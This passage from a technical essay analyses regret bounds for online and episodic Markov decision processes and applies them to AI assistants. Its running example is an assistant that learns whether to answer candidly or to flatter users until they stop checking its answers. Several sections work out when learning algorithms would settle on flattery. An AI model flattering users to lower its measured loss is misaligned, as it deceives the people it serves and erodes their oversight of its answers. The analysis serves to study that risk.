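The 2004 bound is twice the 2009 one because its proof also includes a term for changes in the comparator's policy, although that policy never changes. The always-agreeable assistant has a policy regret of only 0.233 per answer, so none of the guarantees for 10,000 answers rules out flattering the user throughout. The bound of Neu and colleagues rules it out from about 22,000 answers. For a million answers, their bound is about a quarter of the 0.13 per answer that the batch method of Arora and colleagues guarantees without knowing the dynamics.

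The algorithm does better than these numbers imply. With the learning rate that the theorem of Neu and colleagues recommends for 10,000 answers, about 0.0004, its policy regret is about 900, while the bound is about 3,480, although the assistant is still candid only 72% of the time at the end. The rate of 0.0235 gave a regret of about 30, but only because the losses in the example never change, and the theorem has to cover losses that change at the worst moment. The worst-case τ is also pessimistic because, as Even-Dar and colleagues note, only the mixing times of policies that the algorithm uses matter. In the example, MDP-E always has the same share of candid answers in both states, and all such policies have a τ of about 1.09. With a learning rate suited to that value, the guarantee for 10,000 answers is 0.10 per answer, which rules out constant flattery.

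*Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) gives an algorithm that achieves the √T rate without uniform mixing. The algorithm also assumes known dynamics and full information, but in place of mixing it requires that the learner can get from any state to any other by some policy.

### Why the number of states is absent

The number of states, S, does not appear in these bounds because the lemma takes a weighted average of the regrets in the states. If the regret in each state is at most 500, the average is at most 500, whether there are ten states or ten million.

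Treating every policy as an expert gives an average regret of √(S ln A / T) in the idealised setting. Even-Dar and colleagues also analyse a method that adds random noise to the accumulated rewards and calculates the best policy for the result. It runs in polynomial time, but its average regret is higher, at √(SA / T). MDP-E has an average regret of (2τ + 3)√(2 ln A / T). With 100,000 states and a τ of 10, the factor in front of √(ln A / T) is about 316 when policies are treated as experts and about 33 for MDP-E. With only two states, as in the assistant example, treating the four deterministic policies as experts would be better.

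The number of states can still matter through τ, as Neu and colleagues remark. If a process moves only between neighbouring states, the effect of its starting state takes longer to fade when there are more states.

Computation also grows with the number of states. MDP-E stores a weight for every state-action pair, and at every step it solves the equations for the Q-values, which takes on the order of S²(S + A) operations in the worst case. With 10,000 states and ten actions, that is about 10¹² operations per step. A chat assistant's state is the conversation so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ conversations of just ten words.

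Other algorithms avoid calculating Q-values. *Relax but stay in control* (2013) distinguishes methods that compute such values at every step from methods that reduce the online MDP to online linear optimisation. The second kind chooses the share of time to spend on each state-action pair, since the average loss is linear in these shares. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Changing Cost Sequences* (Dick, Gyorgy and Szepesvari, 2014) takes this approach and includes the effect of approximate calculations in its analysis. The method still needs a number for every state-action pair. Updating the policy state by state remains competitive. For problems that restart after a fixed number of steps, *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) shows that it nearly matches the best possible regret when the dynamics are known and the runs are short.

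An error in the Q-values, like an error in a modelled state, can increase the regret per step by up to twice its size. In the example, the developer might plausibly assume that a candid answer raises the chance of the user checking the next one by 0.1, when the true figure is 0.4. The benefit of a candid answer would then appear to be 0.083, less than the 0.1 it adds to the immediate loss, and MDP-E would learn to flatter, as Hedge does with immediate losses.

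A language model does not have a separate learner for each state. It uses the same weights in all conversations, which lets it answer questions it has never seen, but also means that a correction in one conversation can make answers in another worse. The proof needs low regret in every state that the comparator visits. If the comparator is an always-candid assistant, its user spends two-thirds of the time in state G, and MDP-E updates its policy for G even if its own user never goes there. A developer who trains a flattering assistant on that assistant's own conversations has data almost entirely from users in state B, so the assistant's behaviour with users who check depends on how well the training generalises.

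## What mixing demands, and whether deployments mix

The bounds for MDP-E grow with the mixing time τ and give no guarantee if τ is infinite. In the example of the assistant that remembers its user, τ was about 4.5 answers, but that number came from a table of transition probabilities. Without such a table, developers have to infer whether a deployment mixes, and how fast, from its design and from experiments with its users.

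### One step under any policy

Let d and d′ be any two probability distributions over states, and let d₊ and d′₊ be the distributions one step later if the learner follows the same policy from both. Even-Dar and colleagues assume that there is a τ such that, for every policy and every choice of d and d′,

Σ |d₊(s) − d′₊(s)| ≤ e^(−1/τ) Σ |d(s) − d′(s)|,

with sums over all states. Every single step has to shrink the distance between the two distributions by at least the factor e^(−1/τ), which is about 0.37 for τ = 1, 0.90 for τ = 10 and 0.99 for τ = 100.

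Checking pairs of single states is enough. If two copies of the process start in different states and follow the same policy, the overlap between their next-state distributions is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The factor for the pair is one minus this overlap, and the factor for the policy is the largest one over all pairs. If the next-state distributions of two states don't overlap under some policy, that policy's factor is 1 and τ is infinite.

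The condition also has to hold for every policy. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* notes, citing earlier work by Neu and colleagues, that it holds for all policies if it holds for the deterministic ones. A deterministic policy can combine any action in one state with any action in another, so anyone who has the transition table only needs to compare the next-state distributions of state-action pairs. The assistant example requires four comparisons:

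| Answer in G | Answer in B | Chance of G next, from G | Chance of G next, from B | Factor | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| Agreeable | Agreeable | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| Agreeable | Candid | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Candid | Agreeable | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.48 |

Under both constant policies, the effect of the starting state fades quickly. Under the slow policy in the last row, a user who checks keeps checking for five answers on average, and a user who has stopped never starts again, so the starting state matters for longer. A developer who tested only the two constant policies would estimate τ at 1.09, about a quarter of the value the theorem requires.

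### Chat sessions

Suppose a chat assistant has no memory and the state is the transcript of the current conversation. Every turn adds to the transcript, so two different transcripts never become identical. Their overlap is therefore zero, which makes the factor 1 and τ infinite.

Two different transcripts can lead to the same next state only when the session ends, because the next session starts with an empty transcript. Suppose a session ends with probability 1/20 after each turn, whatever the assistant has said. The next-state distributions of any two different transcripts then overlap by 1/20, so the contraction factor is 0.95 and τ = −1/ln 0.95 ≈ 19.5, close to the average session length of 20 turns.

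The condition "whatever the assistant has said" matters because the overlap between two transcripts is the lower of their chances of ending. If some way of answering keeps certain users talking, so that their sessions end with probability 1/200 per turn, τ rises to about 200. Training a model to prolong conversations therefore weakens the guarantee, even if the longer conversations are harmless.

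Cutting the transcript down to the last few messages doesn't help, because a policy can repeat its previous reply word for word, and two copies that start with different replies then differ until the session ends. The problem is worse if the assistant saves notes about its user. A policy that never edits its notes carries them from session to session, so the end of a session no longer brings two copies together, and τ is infinite again. In general, if a policy can preserve some part of the state and nothing outside the policy erases it, the process does not mix.

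*Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and Zhou, 2022) describes uniform mixing as standard in the field but possibly too strong. Chat at least has a finite mixing time, so the remaining question is how many turns it takes for the theorem to guarantee anything.

### How many turns the bounds need

The leading term in the theorem of Even-Dar and colleagues is 4τ²√(ln A / T) per step, which is at most 0.1 when T is at least 1600 τ⁴ ln A. If each step is one answer of 500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰ possible answers, so ln A is about 5,760. For τ = 19.5, T must then be at least about 1.3 × 10¹² steps.

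At 400 million requests a day, Cursor's Tab would need about nine years to reach that number. Even a vacuous bound of 1 requires 13 billion turns, or about a month of Tab's traffic. Counting each token as a step lowers ln A to 11.5 but raises the threshold. An average session then has 10,000 steps, so τ is about 10,000 and the threshold is 1.8 × 10²⁰ tokens, or 3.7 × 10¹⁷ answers, even assuming the developer could assign a loss to every token.

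Now suppose the assistant has effects on its user that halve every 300 turns, which is one month for someone who sends ten messages a day. The factor per turn is 2^(−1/300), which gives τ ≈ 433 and a threshold of about 3 × 10¹⁷ turns, or two million years of Tab's traffic.

Much of this comes from the fourth power of τ, and later analyses need fewer turns. The corrected bound of Neu and colleagues grows with τ^(3/2), so its threshold grows with τ³. According to Zhao and colleagues, the best known rate is of order √(τT ln(SA)), where S is the number of states. They reach it by a reduction in which policy regret is at most the sum of

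- the regret measured with each policy's long-run average loss,
- τ + 1 times the total change in the learner's long-run shares of time per state-action pair, and
- 4(τ + 1) for the starting states.

The second item is a penalty for changing policy. They say that nobody seems to have stated the reduction explicitly before, although its ingredients were already in the work of Even-Dar and colleagues. A standard algorithm that updates the shares of time directly then has a leading term of about 2√((τ + 2) ln(SA) / T) per step. The number of states, S, reappears here, but only inside the logarithm. With transcripts of up to 100,000 tokens, ln S is about 1.15 million.

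| Leading term per turn | Turns needed for 0.1, τ = 19.5 | Turns needed for 0.1, τ = 433 |
|---|---|---|
| 4τ²√(ln A / T) (2009 theorem) | 1.3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| About 2.8τ^(3/2)√(ln A / T) (corrected proof) | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2√((τ + 2) ln(SA) / T) (shares of time) | 1 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

For chat, the last row corresponds to about 25 days of Tab's traffic. The entry for τ = 433 assumes that 100,000 tokens are also enough to describe the user's state of mind.

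A regret bound for learning a fixed but unknown MDP also grows with the square root of mixing time. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration* (2018) gives regret of order √(t S A T), up to logarithms, where t is a related measure of mixing time. Its algorithm needs no knowledge of the dynamics, but S and A are now outside the logarithm, which makes the bound useless for transcripts.

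### Turns per user

Comparing these thresholds with a product's total traffic assumes that turns from different users can be counted together. This assumption holds for chat without memory because a finished session does not affect later ones, so a developer can join different users' sessions into one long process.

Effects on a particular user do not add up in this way. If a million people use a model and the developer updates it after every turn, the model changes a million times between two turns of the same user. Each user's state then lags a million times as far behind the current policy, and the developer has to lower the learning rate to compensate. The lag term depends on the number of turns per user. A user who sends ten messages a day for ten years takes 36,500 turns.

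This limit applies even to a tiny problem. With only two styles of answer and two user states, if the influence halves every 300 turns, the best rate in the table requires about 241,000 turns, or 66 years at ten messages a day. Adding more users does not shorten that time.

### A short list of candidates

In chat, most of the turns are required because the comparison class is so large. The theorems guarantee a loss close to that of the best of all policies, including those that choose any one of 10²⁵⁰⁰ answers after each possible transcript. A developer who wants to do as well as the best of a thousand candidate versions needs far fewer turns.

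The algorithm in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* treats each of N listed policies as an expert and seldom changes its choice. The chance of a switch at any step is at most √(ln N / T), so it makes at most √(T ln N) switches on average. Its regret is at most (4 + 2τ²)√(T ln N) + ln N. The factor 2τ² is larger than necessary. After a switch, the distance between the learner's state distribution and the one that the new policy would have produced shrinks by e^(−1/τ) per step, so the whole switch costs at most τ + 1. Multiplying this by the number of switches gives a regret of at most

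(τ + 5)√(T ln N) + ln N.

For a thousand versions and τ = 19.5, the average falls to 0.1 after about 415,000 turns, which Tab would handle in a minute and a half. The proof uses the mixing condition only for policies on the list, so it still holds if an unlisted version would keep users talking for hundreds of turns.

This means the theorem could apply to a real chat product if the list includes an aligned model and the developer knows, for every turn, what each version's loss would have been on its own path. The second condition concerns feedback rather than mixing.

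Switching policies may also add less loss in practice than the theory suggests. Zhao and colleagues simulated a learner moving around a 10-by-10 grid for 5,000 steps, with losses that changed every 500 steps. One of their algorithms penalises its own policy changes and another ignores them. The second had the worst score when they added the theoretical loss from switching, but the lowest loss in the simulation. They suggest that an algorithm designed for the worst case can be too pessimistic. The grid is an easy test, though, because the learner can cross it in 18 moves and quickly correct a wrong turn.

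### Measuring influence that outlasts a session

The half-life of 300 turns is an assumption that an experiment could test. A developer could randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant, say a candid one and an agreeable one, and after some months give both groups the same version. The developer would then measure how often users in each group catch a planted mistake as the turns go by.

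Under the mixing assumption, k turns after the switch to the common version, the shares of users in each group who catch the mistake can differ by at most e^(−k/τ). Suppose that after 1,000 turns, 40% of one group and 50% of the other still catch it. Then e^(−1000/τ) is at least 0.1, so τ is at least 434. A measurement like this can prove that τ is large but not that it is small, because the groups may differ in some habit that nobody measured, and because the assumption covers every policy while the experiment tries only one common version. Many users will also leave before the thousandth turn, and if one version drives away more of the users who check, the comparison is biased.

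Other kinds of influence require measuring other outcomes. For loss of skill, the developer would compare how well the two groups do a task without the assistant. For beliefs, it would check whether users still accept a claim that one version made. These effects may fade at very different speeds, and τ has to be long enough to cover the slowest one.

Taken literally, that makes τ infinite for nearly any assistant with long-term users, because people remember some of what they read. Most of what they remember hardly affects later losses, but the mixing time measures only how long an influence lasts, regardless of its effect on losses.

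The bound for a short list can be tightened if, under any one listed policy, the expected loss of a turn differs by at most δ between users with different histories. A switch then adds at most δ(τ + 1) to the total loss, instead of τ + 1. In the candid/agreeable example δ is 0.5. If δ were 0.01, an influence with τ = 433 would add at most 4.3 per switch instead of 434. Over ten years of messages from one user, with a thousand listed versions, the bound would fall from about 6 per turn, which is vacuous because a turn's loss is at most 1, to about 0.12. A developer would therefore learn more from measuring the losses that follow an influence than from measuring how long traces of it last.

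### Unichain processes

Several conditions are easier to satisfy than uniform mixing. One is that the MDP is unichain, meaning that under every policy the process ends up in a single set of states to which it keeps returning. The long-run share of time in each state then doesn't depend on the starting state. Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the MDP is unichain and infer that some finite τ exists.

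The inference fails because a unichain MDP can have infinite τ. *Learning in Online MDPs* contains a counterexample, although the paper uses it for another purpose. S states form a ring, and every action moves the process to the next state. Every policy spends an equal share of time in each state, so the MDP is unichain. But two copies that start in different states are never in the same state at the same step, so the factor is 1 and τ is infinite. A deployment whose state includes the day of the week has this structure, since a copy that starts on Monday always remains on a different day from one that starts on Tuesday.

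The ring is nevertheless learnable, because it splits into S separate experts problems with T/S rounds each. The paper uses the ring to prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(ST ln A) on every MDP of this kind. Without mixing, regret can therefore grow with the square root of the number of states, rather than only logarithmically. For the day of the week, this multiplies the regret by only √7, or about 2.6, and a developer can avoid the increase by treating the day as part of the loss function, since no answer affects what day it is.

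The unichain condition appears weaker than the one-step condition, but checking whether an MDP is unichain is also NP-hard, as Even-Dar and colleagues mention, so probably no method is fast in all cases. Checking the one-step condition only needs the pairwise comparisons above.

### Communicating processes

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in finite expected time. The diameter D is the longest of these expected times when the fastest policy is used for each pair of states. Bad policies may still get stuck. The paging computer, for example, does not mix, but it is communicating because its memory holds two pages, so it can reach any memory content in at most two swaps.

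Without mixing, a learner that changes its policy can't wait for its old actions to lose their influence. *Learning in Online MDPs* treats each policy as an expert and uses an experts algorithm that switches rarely. After a switch, the learner works out which state the new policy would be in by now if it had run from the beginning, and moves to that state. From then on, its expected losses are the same as the new policy's.

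If actions have deterministic results, a learner that switches policies can catch up with the new one by finding a path of the right length. The paging computer works out what its memory would have contained two steps from now under the new policy, and reaches that state in exactly two steps by swapping or waiting. Applying the experts algorithm with few switches to the 15,625 policies of the toy problem gives a regret of at most 6√(T × 9.66) + 9.66, or about 0.02 per step over a million steps. MDP-E has no guarantee for this problem.

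With random transitions the learner can miss its target. The paper therefore assumes that some state has a "do nothing" action that leaves the process where it is. After a switch the learner

1. travels to the waiting state,
2. draws a target state at random from the distribution that the new policy would have at a certain later time,
3. sets off so as to arrive at exactly that time, after waiting if necessary, and
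4. starts to follow the new policy if it arrives in the target state, or else returns to the first step.

A further random check makes the learner's distribution exactly right by rejecting some successful arrivals, so that easily reached states are not too frequent. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/(4D) and takes at most 3D steps on average, so a switch takes at most 12D² steps on average. The paper states a looser bound of 48D². The total regret is of order D²√(TS ln A), and the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of states.

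The candid/agreeable example meets all these conditions. The longest trip is from B to G, which takes 2.5 candid answers on average, so D = 2.5 and a switch takes at most 75 answers. With an experts algorithm that switches as rarely as the one for short lists, the guarantee is 0.93 per answer over 10,000 answers and 0.093 over a million. With mixing and the same four policies, the guarantee is 0.11 and 0.011, respectively.

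In this example, the learner can wait only in state B, where an agreeable answer is certain to keep the user. So each time it changes policy, even to one that is always candid, it first flatters the user until they stop checking, and only then tries to catch up with the new policy. The theorem allows this because its bound includes the extra losses and switches are rare, but no developer could defend it to the user.

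Full information matters more for communicating MDPs than for mixing ones. Under bandit feedback, the best possible regret for communicating MDPs is of order T^(2/3), a result the paper cites from earlier work, while mixing MDPs still allow √T regret under an additional assumption.

### Bounded span

A third condition limits the extra loss from being in a bad state. For a fixed loss function and policy, the bias of a state is the total extra loss from starting there, compared with the policy's long-run average. The span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias. Like δ and τ together above, it reflects both how long an influence lasts and how much loss it adds. In the example, the span is 0.83 for both constant policies and 2 for the policy with τ = 4.48. The proof for MDP-E uses mixing to bound Q-values by 2τ + 3, which is about 12 at this τ.

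If the losses never change, a bounded span is a natural substitute for mixing, since it limits the extra loss from starting a policy in a bad state. In a communicating MDP, the best policy's span is at most D, because a learner in a bad state can reach a good one in D steps, losing at most 1 per step.

This argument fails when losses are adversarial. Suppose a process alternates between two states, and the loss is 1 in the first state at even steps, 1 in the second state at odd steps, and 0 otherwise. Each of the two loss functions gives a span of 0.5, but a learner one step out of phase with its comparator can lose 1 at every step while the comparator loses nothing. When losses change, the learner therefore also needs a way to get back in phase, either because the process mixes or because the learner can catch up.

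Bhatia and Sridharan require dynamic stability, a condition that limits the lag term in their regret bound and is closer to what the proof uses. It applies to one learning algorithm and the policies it picks, so a policy that never mixes does no harm if the algorithm never picks it. The condition is hard to check from the outside, because the lag term compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had under a different history.

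### Which deployments meet which condition

| Deployment | One-step mixing | Unichain | Communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without memory | Yes, if every policy leaves a minimum chance that the session ends | Yes, for the same reason | In principle, but with an astronomical diameter |
| Assistant that remembers its user | No, since a policy can keep its notes forever | No | Only if the assistant can rewrite its notes and restore the user's earlier habits |
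| Agent in a live workspace | No, since a policy can leave a file untouched forever | No | For files with backups, but not for messages already sent |
| Sandboxed agent, wiped after each run | Yes, if runs end at random, but not if they have a fixed length | Yes | In principle, but with an astronomical diameter |

For chat, τ and D are both finite but very different. A session of 20 turns gives τ = 19.5, while D is at least the time needed to get a user to type one particular 10,000-word transcript, which is longer than the age of the universe. A process can also mix without being communicating. If a user is new only once, no policy can return to the new-user state, even though that state's influence fades within a few answers.

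Whether the process is communicating for an assistant with memory depends on how the developer defines the state. If the state includes everything the user knows, the process is not communicating, because nobody can make the user forget a fact. If the state includes only whether the user checks answers, the process may well be communicating, but that state may miss influences that matter. The definition also matters for a live workspace. A log that only grows never returns to its earlier contents, so a developer who wants a communicating model has to leave the log out of the state and hope that nothing later depends on it. Messages to colleagues are harder to leave out, because the colleagues' replies depend on them.

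A sandbox with runs of exactly 100 steps behaves like the ring. Two copies at different steps of their runs never meet, so τ is infinite, even though the wipe erases every trace of the agent's actions. But the learner doesn't need the copies to meet, because it starts every run at the same time and from the same state as its comparator. A new policy that takes over at the start of a run therefore has no lag to make up.

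## Resets: treating each conversation or task as an episode

The episodic model generalises the sandbox with fixed-length runs. It divides the process into K episodes of H steps, and the state resets to the same starting state after each one. A bad action can ruin the rest of its episode, but it cannot change where the next one starts, so the theorems' guarantees hold without assuming mixing or a way back from bad states.

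*Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Zimin and Neu, 2013) uses a loss function that stays the same within an episode and may change arbitrarily between episodes. The learner chooses a policy at the start of each episode, follows it for H steps and incurs the losses. Its regret is its total expected loss over all K episodes minus that of the best fixed policy. This is policy regret, and the learner's earlier episodes don't affect the states the fixed policy visits.

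Zimin and Neu also attach the step number to each state, so an episode passes through H layers of states and never visits a state twice. Below, S is the total number of states across all layers. Transcripts already have this structure because every token makes them longer.

Suppose the assistant that gives candid or agreeable answers now serves sessions of three answers, each beginning with a user who checks. An always-candid assistant has an expected loss of 0.84 per session and an always-agreeable one 1.02, as before. The best policy is to answer candidly twice and then agreeably, with an expected loss of 0.74, because flattery in the last answer can't increase any later loss in the episode.

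### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each state s and action a, the probability q(s, a) that the policy visits s and takes a there during an episode. For the best policy in the example it has five entries above zero:

| Answer number | State | Answer | Probability q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | Candid | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | G | Candid | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | B | Candid | 0.2 | 0.7 |
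| 3 | G | Agreeable | 0.72 | 0.1 |
| 3 | B | Agreeable | 0.28 | 0.6 |

Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding up gives 0.74. In general,

expected loss of an episode = Σ q(s, a) ℓ(s, a),

with the sum over all states and actions. The expected loss is therefore linear in q. It is not linear in the policy's own probabilities. An agent that creates a folder with probability p, and then writes a file into it with probability p, produces the file with probability p², and over H steps such products can have H factors.

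Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries must be non-negative, and they must satisfy two kinds of linear equation:

- In each layer they add up to 1.
- For each state after the first, the probability of being there equals the probability of arriving there: Σₐ q(s, a) = Σ q(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), where the second sum runs over the states and actions of the previous layer.

The solutions form a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is q(s, a) divided by the sum of q(s, b) over all actions b.

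The learner's task is now online linear optimisation. In each episode, it picks a point in a fixed polytope, an adversary picks a loss for every coordinate, and the learner's loss is the sum of each coordinate multiplied by its loss. The experts problem is the special case with one state and one step, where the polytope consists of all probability distributions over the options.

An episode can also be scored in ways other than adding up its losses. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) covers any score that is a convex function of the occupancy measure. One of its examples is the worst of several expected totals, which would suit a developer who grades agents separately on correctness, security and cost. The paper's algorithm isn't given the dynamics, so it estimates them and works with confidence sets around the estimates.

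### The relative-entropy update

Zimin and Neu's algorithm, O-REPS, starts with the policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. After episode k it moves to the occupancy measure that minimises

η Σ q(s, a) ℓₖ(s, a) + D(q ‖ qₖ).

D is the relative entropy, D(q ‖ qₖ) = Σ q ln(q/qₖ) − Σ (q − qₖ), which is zero if q = qₖ and grows as the two move apart. The first term favours policies that would have done well in the last episode, and the second keeps the change small. The minimisation splits into two steps:

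1. Multiply each qₖ(s, a) by exp(−ηℓₖ(s, a)), as Hedge does with its weights.
2. Replace the result by the occupancy measure closest to it in relative entropy. This step is a projection, and it is necessary because the multiplied numbers usually violate the equations above.

The projection adjusts the probabilities of earlier actions to account for later losses. In an example with sessions of two answers, the first policy flips a coin for each answer, and η = 1, which is far too large in practice but makes the effect visible. Under this policy the user is in state G at the second answer with probability 0.6. The multiplication step, after rescaling each layer to add up to 1, raises this to 0.71, because losses are lower in G. It also lowers the probability of a candid first answer to 0.475, which would lead to G with a probability of only 0.59. No policy produces both 0.71 and 0.475, so the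 projection gives 0.61 for G and 0.52 for a candid first answer. A candid first answer is now more likely than it was at the start, although its immediate loss is higher. The probability of a candid second answer stays at 0.475, because no losses follow it.

MDP-E achieves the same effect with Q-values. O-REPS instead uses one number per state, found by solving an unconstrained convex minimisation problem. Zimin and Neu leave open whether these numbers are strictly better than Q-values.

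### The two bounds

With full-information feedback, the regret of O-REPS is at most

ηHK + (H ln(SA/H))/η,

where A is the number of actions. The second term measures how far, in relative entropy, the comparator can be from the starting policy. The first is the cost of reacting to each episode's losses. The best η gives a regret of at most 2H√(K ln(SA/H)). An episode's total loss lies between 0 and H, so the average regret, as a share of that range, is at most 2√(ln(SA/H)/K).

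With bandit feedback, O-REPS replaces each loss with an estimate: the observed loss divided by q(s, a) if the episode visited the pair, and zero otherwise. The estimate is right on average, but for rarely visited pairs it is usually zero and occasionally very large. Using these estimates changes the term ηHK to ηSAK, and the bound becomes 2√(HSAK ln(SA/H)), so the number of states now also appears outside the logarithm. Zimin and Neu's lower bounds have the same form as the upper bounds, except that the bandit one has no logarithm. For some MDPs, no algorithm can guarantee regret below 0.03H√(K ln(SA/H)) with full information or 0.04√(HSAK) with bandit feedback.

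For a small problem with 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 steps per episode, average regret falls to 10% of the loss range after about 2,500 episodes with full information and about 1.2 million with bandit feedback.

### Transcripts of 10,000 tokens

If each step is one token, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and conversations of 10,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, so ln S is about 115,000. Under full information, the bound falls to 0.1 of the range when K is 400 × 115,000, or 46 million conversations. The constant is a little larger than necessary, because the theorem treats every layer as if it held an equal share of the states, whereas the early layers contain few transcripts. Summing over the actual layers, as an intermediate line of the proof does, gives about 23 million. Cursor's Tab handles that many requests in an hour and a half, though a Tab request is much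 shorter than a 10,000-token conversation.

The factor of 115,000 is unavoidable in the worst case. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) proves a lower bound of order H√(K × min{H ln A, ln(SA/H)}), and for transcripts both quantities in the minimum are about 115,000. The hard example in the proof is a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state, as it does in a transcript, and the adversary gives each branch a loss unrelated to the others. Real losses are related, since two replies that differ by a comma are about equally good, but a theorem can use this similarity only if it assumes it.

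The paper's own algorithm updates the policy in each state separately. It is a policy-optimisation method, like PPO, which is commonly used to train language models. Its regret is of order √(H³K ln A), which matches O-REPS's rate for transcripts.

Full information is a very strong assumption here. The developer would have to know in advance how users respond to anything the assistant might write, and learn after each conversation the loss of every possible token after every possible transcript. With bandit feedback, √S itself appears in the bound, which is vacuous until the number of conversations K exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, far more than anyone could hold.

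### One score per episode

Most deployments provide even less than bandit feedback, which includes a loss for each step. A user clicks thumbs up or down at the end of a conversation, and a test suite passes or fails a coding agent's finished patch. Theorists call this aggregate bandit feedback. The learner sees its states and actions, but only the total loss of the episode. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) gives multi-turn dialogue with a language model as an example.

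A Q-value counts only the losses from a step onwards, which can't be recovered from the episode's total loss. The solution instead uses the U-value, the expected loss of the whole episode given that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. The U-value exceeds the Q-value by the expected loss before s. That earlier loss can't depend on the action in s, so the differences between actions are the same for U-values as for Q-values, and only these differences matter for regret. A developer can estimate U-values from final scores alone.

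The learner gets noisier feedback when it sees only the total loss of each episode. If S′ is the number of states per step and the dynamics are known, its regret is then of order H²√(S′AK), and provably no algorithm can do better in general. When the learner sees each step's loss, the regret is of order H√(S′AK). The extra factor of H means the learner needs H² times as many episodes to reach the same average regret, which is 400 times as many for a conversation of 20 turns.

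*Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that reaches the same rate for adversarial losses, but whose regret grows only like ln K if the losses come from a fixed distribution. The developer doesn't have to know which case applies. The paper also scales the total loss of an episode to lie between 0 and 1 instead of limiting each step's loss. This fits pass/fail grading, where the entire loss can come from the final step.

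All these bounds still contain the number of states. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) replaces it with the number d of features that describe a state and action, assuming that losses and transition probabilities are exactly linear in those features. Its algorithm is the first for this setting with √K regret and polynomial running time. However, the regret is of order d⁵H^(9/2)√K, which is too large for the guarantee to be usable. With ten features and 20 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per episode takes more than 10²¹ episodes to fall to 0.1 of the range.

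The learner also has to see the states. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) considers a learner that sees only the final score. Even if rewards come from a fixed distribution and there are only two states per step, the regret can be as large as A^(H/2)√K. With A = 2 actions and H = 20 steps, learning can take around 100 million episodes. An AI assistant falls between seeing the states and seeing only the score, since its developer can read the transcript but not the user's state of mind.

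| Source | Setting | Regret, up to constants and logarithms | Range of an episode's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancewicki and Mansour | Known dynamics | H²√(S′AK) | 0 to H |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | Unknown dynamics | H³S′√(AK) | 0 to H |
| Ito and colleagues | Known dynamics | √(HSAK) | 0 to 1 |
| Ito and colleagues | Unknown dynamics | √((A + H)S²AHK) | 0 to 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Unknown dynamics, linear in d features | d⁵H^(9/2)√K | 0 to H |
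| Zhuo and colleagues | Unknown dynamics, hidden states, fixed reward distribution | Between A^(H/2)√K and about (Ak)^H√K, with k states per step | 0 to 1 |

### One version per episode

A simpler way to use resets is for the developer to choose one of N candidate versions and use it for a whole episode. Each episode is then a single round of the experts problem, and its final score is the loss of the chosen version. The developer doesn't need to know the states or the dynamics.

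*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as a baseline for coding agents that are scored once per task. The candidates are different ways of steering the model by modifying its internal activations. The baseline, EXP3, is Hedge with the observed loss divided by the probability of the choice. Its regret is of order √(N ln N × ΣLᵦ²), where N is the number of candidates and Lᵦ is the number of turns in task b. If all tasks are equally long and the constant is 2, average regret per task falls to 0.1 of the range of a task's loss after about 9,200 tasks for ten candidates and 2.8 million for a thousand.

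With full information, Hedge would need only 115 and 345 tasks. In a sandbox, the developer can get full information by running every version on a copy of each task. For a thousand versions this takes 345,000 runs, about an eighth as many as EXP3 needs.

The paper's main algorithm can also switch versions within a task, using predictions of how well each would do on the next turn. Its regret shrinks as the predictions improve. But the paper's model assumes that a turn's reward depends only on the version used in that turn, not on what earlier turns did to the code, so within each task the guarantee has the same weakness as external regret. The baseline avoids this weakness because it keeps one version for the whole task, so the version's reward includes the effects of its own earlier mistakes.

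### Whether deployments reset

The episodic theorems assume that each episode starts from the same state or the same distribution of states, that the learner's actions in earlier episodes affect the current one only through the learner's updates, and that the adversary sets each episode's losses without reacting to the learner. The environment may have an unobserved part, as in the model of Neu and colleagues, provided that the learner's actions do not affect it.

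A chat assistant without memory starts each session without the earlier transcript, but the user remembers the conversation. Suppose that in the example with three answers per session, users return in the state the last session left them in. The best policy under the reset assumption ends every session with flattery, so the user starts the next session in G only 24% of the time. Its average loss is 1.33 per session instead of the predicted 0.74, while always being candid would give 1.10. With only one answer per session, the best policy under the reset assumption is to flatter every time.

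The theorem of Ito and colleagues does not fully cover such users. It allows an episode's losses to depend on what the learner did in earlier episodes, but the comparator is evaluated on those same losses, including those that arose only because of the learner's behaviour. The theorem again bounds external regret, with whole conversations in place of single answers.

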